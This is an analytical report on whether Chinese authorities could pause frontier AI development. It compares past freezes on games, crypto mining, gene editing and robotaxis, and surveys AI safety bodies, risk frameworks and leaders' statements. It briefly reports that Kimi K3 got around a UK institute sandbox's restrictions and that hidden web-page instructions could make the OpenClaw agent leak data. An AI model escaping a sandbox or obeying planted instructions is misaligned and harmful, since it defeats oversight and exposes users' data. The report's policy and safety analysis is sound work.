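Revenue from mobile games still grew in 2018, the year of the freeze, but by 15.4 percent, compared with 41.7 percent the year before, according to Ouyang (2019), in *Approval freeze chills mobile game market*. Some of that slowdown may have happened without the freeze, because experts thought the market was close to saturation. Tencent's profit fell by 32 percent in the last quarter of the year, but Chen (2019), in *Tencent Profit Plummets After China’s Gaming-Approval Freeze*, also points to write-downs on investments and heavy spending on other businesses. Small companies had less to fall back on, and Feiyu Technology, a developer in Xiamen, lost 37 percent of its revenue,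 according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gaming freeze in 2018 hits small-time developers hard*.

In December 2018, an official named Feng Shixin announced at an industry conference that regulators had reviewed a first batch of games. Feng warned that the rest would take a while because so many were waiting (Pan and Gong, 2018, *Games developers still cautious after China restores license approval*). The first 80 approvals included nothing from Tencent or NetEase, the two largest publishers (Caixin Global, 2018). Regulators briefly stopped the approval process again in early 2019. This time companies could still submit games to local authorities, but those authorities would not pass them on.

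The backlog of unreleased games is good evidence that the freeze delayed releases without stopping development. A freeze on AI filings would probably produce a similar backlog of finished models. But AI developers could use their unreleased models to help build the next ones, whereas a studio has little use for an unreleased game.

The second long freeze began after July 2021, when regulators approved 87 games. They approved no more until 8 April 2022, and then only 45, about half the usual monthly number. The government never officially acknowledged or explained the freeze, according to Marketing-Interactive's *China approves 45 video games after a nine-month hiatus*. It came during a wider crackdown on technology companies, in which regulators also limited children to three hours of online games a week.

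About 14,000 small studios and related companies closed during the first months of this freeze, according to the South China Morning Post's *China gaming crackdown*, while the largest publisher looked for growth overseas. The freeze cannot have caused all of these closures. GamesIndustry.biz's *Around 14,000 studios in China shut down amid ongoing licensing freeze* traces the number to a state-run newspaper, which also estimated that 18,000 gaming companies closed in 2020, when approvals were running normally. The monthly rate still seems to have risen, since the 14,000 closures happened in less than a year.

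Approvals resumed gradually. Tencent waited longest among the big companies for a major title, receiving its first in 18 months in November 2022 (Hong Kong Free Press, 2022). Regulators could therefore reopen the market while holding back a particular company. They also showed concern for the industry's health in December 2023, when they approved 105 games just after proposed restrictions had caused gaming shares to collapse (Fortune, 2023).

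### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners compete for new coins by using specialised computers to solve a mathematical puzzle. The machines fill warehouses and use a lot of electricity, so closing them down is a closer parallel to closing an AI data centre than a licence freeze is.

In May 2021, a State Council committee on financial stability called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining. Provincial governments closed many sites over the following weeks, and in September the NDRC and other agencies announced a nationwide ban, a sequence Forkast also reports.

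The best-known estimates of the ban's effect come from the University of Cambridge and measure hashrate, the number of guesses per second that miners' computers make at the puzzle. TechSpot's *Bitcoin mining bounces back in China* gives the Cambridge estimate for 2019, and The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China* gives an approximate share from before the ban. The later figures are from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

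| Date | China's estimated share of world hashrate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% |
| Shortly before the ban | About half |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.29% |
| January 2022 | 21.11% |

Hidden Bitcoin mining in China grew between September and January. Cambridge estimated it at 30.47 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second in September, and its January figures imply nearly 40. China's share of the world total still fell slightly, because mining elsewhere grew faster.

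Cambridge's method probably exaggerates both the collapse and the recovery. Its data come from mining pools, groups of miners who combine computing power and share rewards. The pools report where their members connect from, so a miner who uses a virtual private network can appear to be in another country. The data put Germany at 3.06 percent of the world total and Ireland at 1.97 percent, although Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either.

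A return from nothing to more than a fifth of the world total in one month is also physically implausible, because miners would have needed time to find or build hidden sites. The researchers think many kept mining over the summer, hid by using foreign connections, and later grew confident enough to switch to Chinese ones, which are faster and so more profitable. The January estimate could still be too low if some miners still appeared to be abroad.

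The hashrate of the whole Bitcoin network is better evidence that the crackdown worked at first, because it doesn't depend on where miners claim to be. It fell to 57.47 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had recovered to 193.64, close to its level before the ban. Figures for a single day are noisy, but a fall of this size means that many machines went offline.

Many of those machines then moved abroad. By August 2021, Kazakhstan had 18.10 percent of the world's hashrate. The American total rose from 26.18 exahashes per second in June 2021 to 70.97 in January 2022, although it had been growing before the ban. The network's total hashrate reached a new record in February 2022. Beijing had removed much of the mining from its own territory, but the worldwide amount fell for no more than about six months.

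The miners who stayed in China used off-grid electricity and spread their machines across small sites. The ban remained in force, but within months a large part of the industry was operating again.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Four days after the news broke, the government ordered the research group to stop (Sherman, 2018, *China Stops Controversial Human Gene-Editing Program*).

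Accounts of the order differ on how much research it stopped. DW's *China stops research into gene-editing after 'CRISPR baby'* (2018) describes a temporary halt to all research on editing human genes. But the official wording, which BusinessLIVE (2018) quotes from the state news agency, refers only to the research activities of "relevant personnel". It names the health ministry, the science ministry and the China Association for Science and Technology as the bodies behind the announcement. The National Health Commission's *Researcher who edited human gene suspended* (2018) mentions only He Jiankui's suspension from scientific work. The official wording better supports the narrower reading, so the case shows that Beijing can stop named researchers within days but is much weaker evidence that it can stop an entire field.

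The order also came too late to prevent the experiment, since the twins had already been born. Science vice minister Xu Nanping called He's work a blatant violation of Chinese laws and regulations, so the existing rules had not stopped it. An AI laboratory working on an unreleased model could be just as hard to catch in time.

A court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019. Amendment XI to the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or animal if the circumstances are serious. The offence does not cover editing an embryo in a laboratory dish. Chinese lawmakers thus separated research from use, much as the generative AI rules do, even though the scandal began with research.

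No comparable figures show whether other Chinese laboratories obeyed, or when the temporary halt ended.

### Suspensions of AI products in 2026

The best-documented recent case with a safety trigger involves Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless taxi service. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 of its cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Police reported no injuries, but Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) describes several rear-end collisions and passengers stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. It says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, triggering a safety routine that stopped them where they were. Baidu had not published the cause or details of its repairs by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

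Apollo Go suspended its entire Wuhan service the next day. In April, three agencies including the industry ministry called in officials from cities with driverless cars and told them to carry out safety reviews. The authorities also stopped issuing new permits nationwide, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, begin new tests or expand to other cities.

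Reuters could not immediately verify the permit freeze (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*), but later events support the account. On 21 July, the driving-software company Momenta announced that it had permission to test in Shenzhen (Gasgoo, *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License*, 2026). Tessier (*Robotaxis en Chine*, 2026) and San Vicente (*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026) both treat July as the end of a freeze of several months.

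One company's failure thus led officials to restrict its competitors too, as a national AI pause would need to do. But the restriction on competitors was mild. Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally in April. Orders for Baidu's driverless service in Shenzhen also rose about 170 percent from the second quarter to the third, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

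The halt in Wuhan lasted longer. Passengers booked rides in some outlying districts in August, but in November local authorities said Apollo Go was still testing on roads in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service. Meanwhile, officials completed a draft of a mandatory national standard that would require a driverless car to handle a lost connection safely on its own. This resembles a technical condition for resuming service, though nobody has said publicly that Apollo Go must meet the standard before it returns in full. This was at least the second such freeze. Regulators had stopped issuing permits for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs.

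#### Companion chatbots

Rules on humanlike AI services led to a broader withdrawal of products on 15 July 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance had told users on 4 July that they would remove features for building and chatting with custom characters, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). Tencent also withdrew its AI companions, according to Stanciuc's *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (2026).

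The rules allow companion chatbots but forbid services from manipulating users' feelings in ways that lead to poor decisions. They also require warnings about dependence and bar services from aiming to replace social interaction. The companies went further and closed the functions altogether. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an industry observer who thought they might also have wanted to spend less on products that made little money. ByteDance cited only a "product adjustment".

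Three of China's largest AI companies can evidently withdraw a popular product quickly when regulators set a date. But they gave up little, since their main chatbots and agents that carry out tasks such as shopping stayed online. ByteDance steered users towards another of its apps for AI characters, and some users tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere from old conversations. The companies also did not have to stop improving the underlying models.

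The CAC's 2026 campaign against abuses of AI reached many more products. Its targets included missing filings and registrations from the start, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), and Huawei added a check for them to its app store. Officials also took down nine open-source datasets. This was the only listed result that might affect training, and other developers could already have copied the datasets.

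### How similar these cases are to an AI pause

An AI pause would differ from the earlier halts in how much Beijing values the technology, how many organisations would have to stop and how easily they could hide.

| Activity | Strategic value to Beijing | Organisations involved | Ease of hiding it | Did leaders want it to survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Low | Thousands of studios | Development easy, sales hard | Yes, with tighter controls |
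| Cryptocurrency mining | Low | Many scattered operators | Fairly easy at small sites | No |
| Editing embryos for birth | Low, though gene editing has wider value | One known team | Easy until announced | No, but gene research yes |
| Driverless taxis | High | A few large companies | Very hard | Yes |
| Frontier AI development | Very high | Roughly ten leading developers | Hard for large training runs, easier for other research | Yes |

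The small number of frontier developers would help a pause. Officials could contact all of them in a day, which was not possible with thousands of game studios or miners. A large pretraining run is also harder to conceal than a Bitcoin mine. Mining machines hardly need to communicate, so their owners can scatter them, but the chips in a pretraining run usually have to exchange huge amounts of data over fast connections, which favours a few big sites with large power supplies.

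The comparison with cryptocurrency mining is less reassuring for the rest of frontier development. Reinforcement learning and small experiments are easier to divide among sites. Researchers can also improve algorithms with modest computing power, and they could hide some of this work in ordinary data centres that serve customers. Miners exploited such opportunities quickly when the rewards were high. AI developers could also move work abroad, as miners did, since Chinese AI companies already rent computing power in other countries.

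Companies probably behave differently during a halt if they expect to reopen. Cryptocurrency miners had no legal future in China, so those who stayed and hid risked little beyond punishment and the loss of their equipment. Game publishers expected to need licences again, which gave them good reason to stay on good terms with regulators. AI developers are in a similar position to the publishers because they will need future filings, chips and data centres. They might therefore comply better with a temporary pause than with a permanent ban.

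But a government that wants an industry to survive also has a reason to end a halt early. The long game freezes lasted eight to nine months, and the 2026 freeze on new permits for driverless cars lasted only about three, even though it followed a public failure. In both industries, officials limited the economic cost by letting existing products continue, and most of the driverless cars stayed on the road. Driverless cars are the better guide to how Beijing would handle a halt to frontier AI training, because it sees them as part of a technological race with the United States. A training halt would cost more and might have to last much longer, possibly without any visible accident to justify it.

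## The safety association and other bodies that could raise an alarm

The 2026 freeze on driverless cars followed a breakdown that blocked traffic in a large city. A dangerous model inside a laboratory might give no public sign, so officials would need someone to test it and report the result. CnAISDA has no known testers of its own, though it seems the natural candidate because its founders present it as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. Some of its members do test models, but they have no known power to stop one.

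### The launch in Paris

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that study the risks of AI, and some of them study catastrophic risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit, which China attended. An international network of institutes held its first meeting a year later, and China was not among the ten founding members. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) attributes this at least partly to China having no institute of its own.

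Several Chinese groups wanted to serve as the country's AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai and websites that purported to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. CnAISDA combined existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose among them. It debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit.

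DigiChina listed eight members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)

CAICT and CCID both come under the industry ministry, MIIT. CCID is the surprising choice because it has done little work on AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues think it may have been included to provide administrative support or represent industry's interests.

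The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". "Network" describes it better than the English "association". The English name also puts safety before development, perhaps to suit foreign audiences. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, can also mean security.

CnAISDA's leading figures probably have more influence than the organisation. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced the association in Paris and in a newspaper article, although its website did not list her. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI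 might cause human extinction. People with these connections could warn senior officials even if CnAISDA had no formal channel for doing so.

Fu wrote that the association had government support. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the NDRC, became the first official to confirm this publicly, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. This fits Sheehan's information that the association comes under the NDRC.

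The support apparently did not include resources. Four months after CnAISDA's launch, Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. Geopolitechs, whose author attended several events around the Paris summit, called it a loose network without a secretariat or executive body.

Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions of AI. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents, which is broad evidence for an organisation about which little was public, though readers cannot easily check the interviews. The study appeared so early that CnAISDA might not yet have started domestic work. But CnAISDA's own website also gave international representation as its purpose, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*,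 a later article by the same researchers, still found no dedicated staff or budget.

### What changed by late 2026

CnAISDA has become more active since then, mostly at the World AI Conference, a large annual event in Shanghai with strong government backing. In July 2025 it organised the conference's first main session on AI safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that people could use advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

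In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed workshop on frontier AI and critical infrastructure at the conference. More than 70 people attended, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety capability, a scale that rates how developed an organisation's safety practices are.

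This is real work on evaluations and standards, but it came from the member institutions. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which co-hosted the workshop, still describes CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" and lists the same eight members as in 2025. It mentions no secretariat and no tests by CnAISDA. Participants at the workshop also discussed what role AI safety institutions should have, so the members may not have settled that question.

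Paul Triolo, writing for Asia Society after the 2026 conference, argues that foreign observers were probably wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. The Chinese government spreads the work across several organisations, as it does in semiconductors and quantum technology. Triolo says Shanghai builds the tools for testing models, while institutions in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why.

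That division may suit research but could cause trouble in an emergency. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory considered a model dangerous and CAICT did not, officials would have to choose between the assessments of two state-backed bodies. CnAISDA has no public procedure for settling such a disagreement.

### Comparison with the British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models themselves. They look for abilities that could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and they have jointly evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

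| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models before release | None known | By agreement with developers | By voluntary agreement with developers |
| Testing staff | None of its own known, though members have testers | More than 100 staff in total in 2025 | Has its own testers |
| Developers' duty to report dangers to it | None known | None known | None known |
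| Power to order a stop | None known | None when founded | None |

The clearest difference is in resources. Singer and colleagues put the British institute's initial budget at £50 million a year, or about $68 million. Its work also covers Chinese models. In August 2026, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions in one of the institute's sandboxes. The first official warning about a Chinese model could therefore come from the British institute, though Beijing might not trust it.

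Neither Western institute could start a pause by itself. CAISI cannot block a release, and the British government set up its institute for research and testing, without regulatory powers. If its testers found that a model could help design a pathogen, they could warn the developer and British ministers. The ministers would then have to persuade the developer to stop or find a legal power to compel it, and most of the leading Western developers are American.

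The filing procedure gives the CAC a stronger right of access, but CnAISDA has no known part in it. If the Chinese government wanted early warning of dangerous capabilities, it could bring CnAISDA's testers into the CAC's reviews, which would probably be quicker than building a new institute. Even then, the testers would normally see a model only after its main training run.

### Who could supply the finding

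#### Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the best technical means of detecting a dangerous model. It trains large models itself, so its engineers know how they work from the inside. Triolo notes that good testing can require access to saved versions of a model and its internal activity, and an understanding of how safety training changes its abilities. The laboratory's OpenCompass platform covers hundreds of benchmarks for both open and proprietary models. The laboratory has also used Inspect, a program from the British institute, to test for frontier risks, which should make its methods easier for foreign experts to follow.

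But the laboratory also develops models that compete with those it would judge. A company facing a halt could call the laboratory's finding self-interested, and the laboratory would have a reason to be lenient with its own models. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its results automatically affect a regulator's decision.

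Open weights remove part of this problem, because the laboratory can download a model such as Kimi K3 and test it without Moonshot's permission. But by then anyone else can download it too, so a warning would come too late to contain that model. Officials could still use the warning as a reason to stop its successor.

#### CAICT

CAICT is closer to the government, and its results could easily reach the industry ministry. In February 2026 it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which added tests for deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. It also added tests for AI agents and for particular settings such as energy, finance and transport.

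CAICT has so far published results for only a small part of this list. Its 2025 results covered only hallucinations and code-writing models. Its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 also covered only some of the benchmark's risks.

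CAICT usually publishes its results without naming the models, so the public cannot tell which developer should stop. The ministry may learn the names privately. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes companies registering for the assessments by invitation, so a developer that expected a bad result could apparently choose not to register.

State bodies began work on another safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). Chen mentions concerns including data leaks and hallucinations. These are serious for a bank or hospital that uses AI, but they would not normally justify stopping frontier development.

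#### The national cyber emergency centre

CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, has the most experience of warning the public quickly. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's behalf by, for instance, opening files and sending messages, spread rapidly in China. In mid-March CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make OpenClaw leak data, and that it might misunderstand what its user wanted. The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, reported the warning, and WeChat users forwarded the report more than 100,000 times.

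MIIT had already issued an alert through its vulnerability database in February, and the Ministry of State Security published a safety manual about a week after CNCERT's warning. CNCERT then wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. The response was fast and broad, but all of it concerned software already in use, and the authorities mainly told people how to run OpenClaw more safely. The episode is little evidence of whether CNCERT could spot a dangerous model that only its developer had seen.

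#### From a test result to an order

In March 2026 TC260 brought several of these organisations together in a new working group on AI safety standards. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it. Its vice-chairs come from a research institute of the police ministry, the state centre that evaluates information technology security, CNCERT and CAICT. At the first meeting, Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks. The group can turn a test into a national standard, but that takes much longer than an emergency would allow.

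Suppose CAICT tested a company's unreleased model and found that it could plan an effective attack on a power grid. CAICT could inform the industry ministry, which could ask the CAC to delay the model's filing. CAICT could also report the result to AI ethics review panels, or ask higher officials to phone the company. Each step would depend on someone's judgment, because no published rule requires a halt after a particular test result.

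Some experts have proposed filling this gap. A report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to the CAC, called for international emergency protocols that would suspend risky experiments and halt model deployment after experts identified a catastrophic risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* says the report could influence the CAC, but notes that official summaries of the conference's main sessions hardly mentioned AI. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, want a permanent centre where regulators, companies and safety experts would jointly assess the risks of open-source AI. The scholars would grade models by their capability and how widely they could spread. Such a centre would come closer than CnAISDA to a national alarm for open models, but it is only a proposal.

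### Yellow lines and red lines

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, gives Chinese developers a more explicit link between test results and a halt. It covers seven areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development that runs without human control
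- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The framework's yellow lines (early warnings) and red lines (unacceptable risks) create three zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should add safeguards and restrict the release. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

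Testers judge a model's risk by its test scores, where it will run, and who or what might cause harm with it. This makes the judgment more realistic, because a model that can write malicious software is less dangerous on an isolated machine than as a free download. But it also lets a developer argue that a very capable model is safe as long as it stays inside the company.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory used the framework to test 18 leading Chinese and foreign models. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

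Those results are now more than a year old. Concordia AI runs a separate platform that monitors frontier models, and in August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*. In May it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. There is no public sign that Chinese officials stopped any model in response. The case shows that an organisation in China can announce publicly that models have crossed a threshold without a halt following. Officials might respond differently to a warning from CAICT or CNCERT, since Concordia's threshold has no legal force.

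Some developers have limited their own models. In September and October, Concordia AI reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages and that Kimi had curbed cyber offence. Both measures are milder than a pause and allow the companies to continue training.

### The companies' commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The alliance is a consortium of companies under MIIT's guidance, with close ties to CAICT. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect their data and infrastructure, be more transparent about their models and advance research on frontier safety.

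CAICT released a revised version at CnAISDA's session in July 2025. It changed the promise on frontier safety to one to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and assess misuse in high-risk situations, but defined neither term. It also added a promise that companies would take part in international discussions.

Accounts differ on who supports the revised version. The Concordia AI newsletter counted five new signatories (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) in addition to the original 17. AI Frontiers found that DeepSeek and some other important companies were missing from the second round. Both could be right if the official website lists every company that signed either version.

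None of the commitments is a promise to pause. In this respect they are weaker than the international commitments that AI companies first made in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Zhipu signed in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI followed in early 2025. AI Frontiers found that none of the three had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by late 2025, and that compliance among companies elsewhere was patchy.

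It is hard to tell how well companies keep the domestic commitments. CAICT has published summaries of 43 common practices, but Concordia found them too general to show what any one company does. The first commitment, to have a safety team, might be the most useful in a halt. If the team is a working one, officials can contact someone who should know which training runs and models matter. But the team works for the company, and the commitments do not require it to report its findings to the government.

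### The World AI Cooperation Organization

If CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China abroad, a larger Chinese-led organisation could make it redundant, and one prediction is that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will displace it. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

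Unlike CnAISDA, WAICO has governments as members and an agreement that provides for a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. The three priorities that SESEC lists for WAICO are training people in developing countries, matching them with suppliers of AI technology and supporting the United Nations' work on AI. Testing frontier models is not among them, though the agreement mentions reducing risks and promoting safe AI.

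The two bodies also deal with different countries. WAICO's 37 members are mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and none is a major Western democracy. CnAISDA's workshop, held two days after the signing, included participants from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, none of which had joined WAICO. Safety institutes in such countries would still need a Chinese counterpart, and WAICO would be a poor substitute for one because their countries are not members.

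The evidence so far counts against the prediction. It could still come partly true if officials give WAICO most of their attention and money and CnAISDA is reduced to hosting occasional workshops. WAICO's council can also create working groups, perhaps including one on safety testing. Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to Asia Society's account of the 2026 conference, found that several people there supported an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. WAICO might try to host something similar. But its agreement stresses respect for national sovereignty, so its testers would probably need Beijing's permission to examine an unreleased Chinese model.

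## Who would order a halt and whether they would want one

No Chinese rule requires a halt after a bad test result, so a halt would be a political decision. Only the top Party leaders, in practice probably Xi Jinping, could impose one on every developer. Xi and other senior figures spoke more openly in 2026 about losing control of AI, but there is no public sign that any of them wants Chinese developers to slow down.

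### How a decision would reach the top

If CAICT reported a dangerous unreleased model to the industry ministry, the minister could phone the company. But Chinese ministries of equal rank cannot give each other orders, so the minister could not make the economic planners at the NDRC close a data centre or the CAC freeze filings. Different senior leaders oversee these agencies, so an order binding all of them would have to come from the Politburo Standing Committee or Xi.

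Military laboratories would also need an order from Xi, because the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which he chairs, and not to the civilian ministries. On 25 November 2026 the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published a commentary by Zhang Xicheng arguing that the armed forces had no choice but to race ahead of their rivals in preparing for AI-driven warfare. The commentary covered command systems, drones and training exercises, not frontier models, but officers who share this view would probably ask for an exemption from any halt.

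The civilian agencies would disagree too. The NDRC is responsible for growth, and the industry ministry promotes the companies a halt would stop. The CAC has less to lose, and a halt might increase its influence. Each agency can also call on its own experts, so the leaders might hear several accounts of how dangerous the model was before any advice on what to do.

The Ministry of State Security could also bring a warning to the leaders. Greitens (2025) describes a ministry that has become more prominent and apparently more influential under Xi, who puts security at the centre of government. If the ministry presented the danger as a threat to the state, its warning might get the leaders' attention faster than one from a technical institute.

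Because so few people make the decision, a halt would not need a legislative vote or the companies' agreement. But every step before the order depends on officials reporting bad news to their superiors, and some of those officials have careers that depend on the industry's success. News of a dangerous model might reach Xi a month late, even if he then decided within a day.

Whether China's leaders would want a halt also depends on how they see the country's position in the AI race. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) find that policy has cycled between control and growth since 2017, depending on how advanced the leadership thinks Chinese technology is and on the state of the economy. If that pattern holds, leaders will accept stricter rules more readily when they feel confident about China's AI than when they think the country is falling behind. Even confident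 leaders might resist a halt, however, because it could turn China's strong position into a weak one.

### Fast orders and uneven enforcement

Chinese authorities often enforce a new priority through a campaign. Central leaders name a problem, and agencies at every level put other work aside to deal with it for a limited time and report their results. Campaigns get quick action because local officials want to be seen responding. They are less effective at sustaining that action, since officials move on to the next priority while the people the campaign targeted still have the same reasons to carry on.

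The ban on cryptocurrency mining followed this course. A campaign's reported results can also mislead. Officials in the CAC's 2026 campaign against AI abuses could count the products they had dealt with, but training runs that did not happen are much harder to count, so a local government could report a successful halt without checking anything.

Many local governments would also have a financial reason not to check, because they fund AI companies. For example, a province might have invested in a start-up and in the computing centre the start-up rents. If Beijing banned training runs above a certain size, the start-up could describe its run as minor adjustments to an existing model. The provincial inspectors may not know enough to challenge that description, and their government would lose money if they did. Beijing could send its own inspectors, but only to some of the sites.

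Central guidance can also be vague about where it applies, as the unpublished guidance on chips in state-funded data centres apparently was. If a halt were issued through similar guidance, provinces could interpret it differently.

These problems would be smaller for the few leading developers, because central officials could deal with them directly rather than through the provinces. Enforcement would probably be weakest at smaller companies and rented computing centres. That might hardly matter in a halt of a few weeks, but over a year or two, with more chips and better training methods, some smaller companies could reach the level at which the leaders had stopped.

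### What Chinese leaders say about losing control

Chinese officials talked about keeping AI under human control well before 2026. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum about "reckless competition among countries" and compared its result to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for an international halt and so had a reason to pick encouraging passages. Both men were speaking to foreign audiences about international rules, and neither offered to stop any AI work in China.

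#### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi gave his most direct public warning on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he said that AI was advancing at a "staggering speed" and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, much as he had at the Politburo study session in April 2025.

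Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that Xi's mention of "loss of control" was his first known reference to it as a risk specific to AI. Her comment appears in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' responses to the conference. Xi had raised the subject at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed how prominently he placed the risks. Chinese leaders used to put safety near the end of their remarks or mention it briefly alongside other topics.

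It is less clear what Xi meant. Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She is not convinced that the leaders share many Western researchers' worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intended. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks is a clue that they might, because an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself.

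Lu thinks the change in tone partly reflects China's progress. When Chinese models were far behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as other countries' problem. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, Beijing also has to show foreign audiences that it takes the risks seriously. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

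In the rest of the speech, Xi argued for more AI. He called it a "rare, historic opportunity", praised the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy, and compared the technology to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. None of the five specialists in DigiChina's collection predicted a halt to training.

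#### The security minister's article

On 13 September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an article on AI in a magazine run by the CAC. It lists many dangers, most of which involve people using AI against China. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports Chen's warnings that hostile forces could spread political rumours cheaply and on a huge scale, that AI made it easier to find and attack weak points in computer systems, and that foreign intelligence agencies were using it to collect sensitive data. China Daily's summary mentions no danger from an AI system acting on its own.

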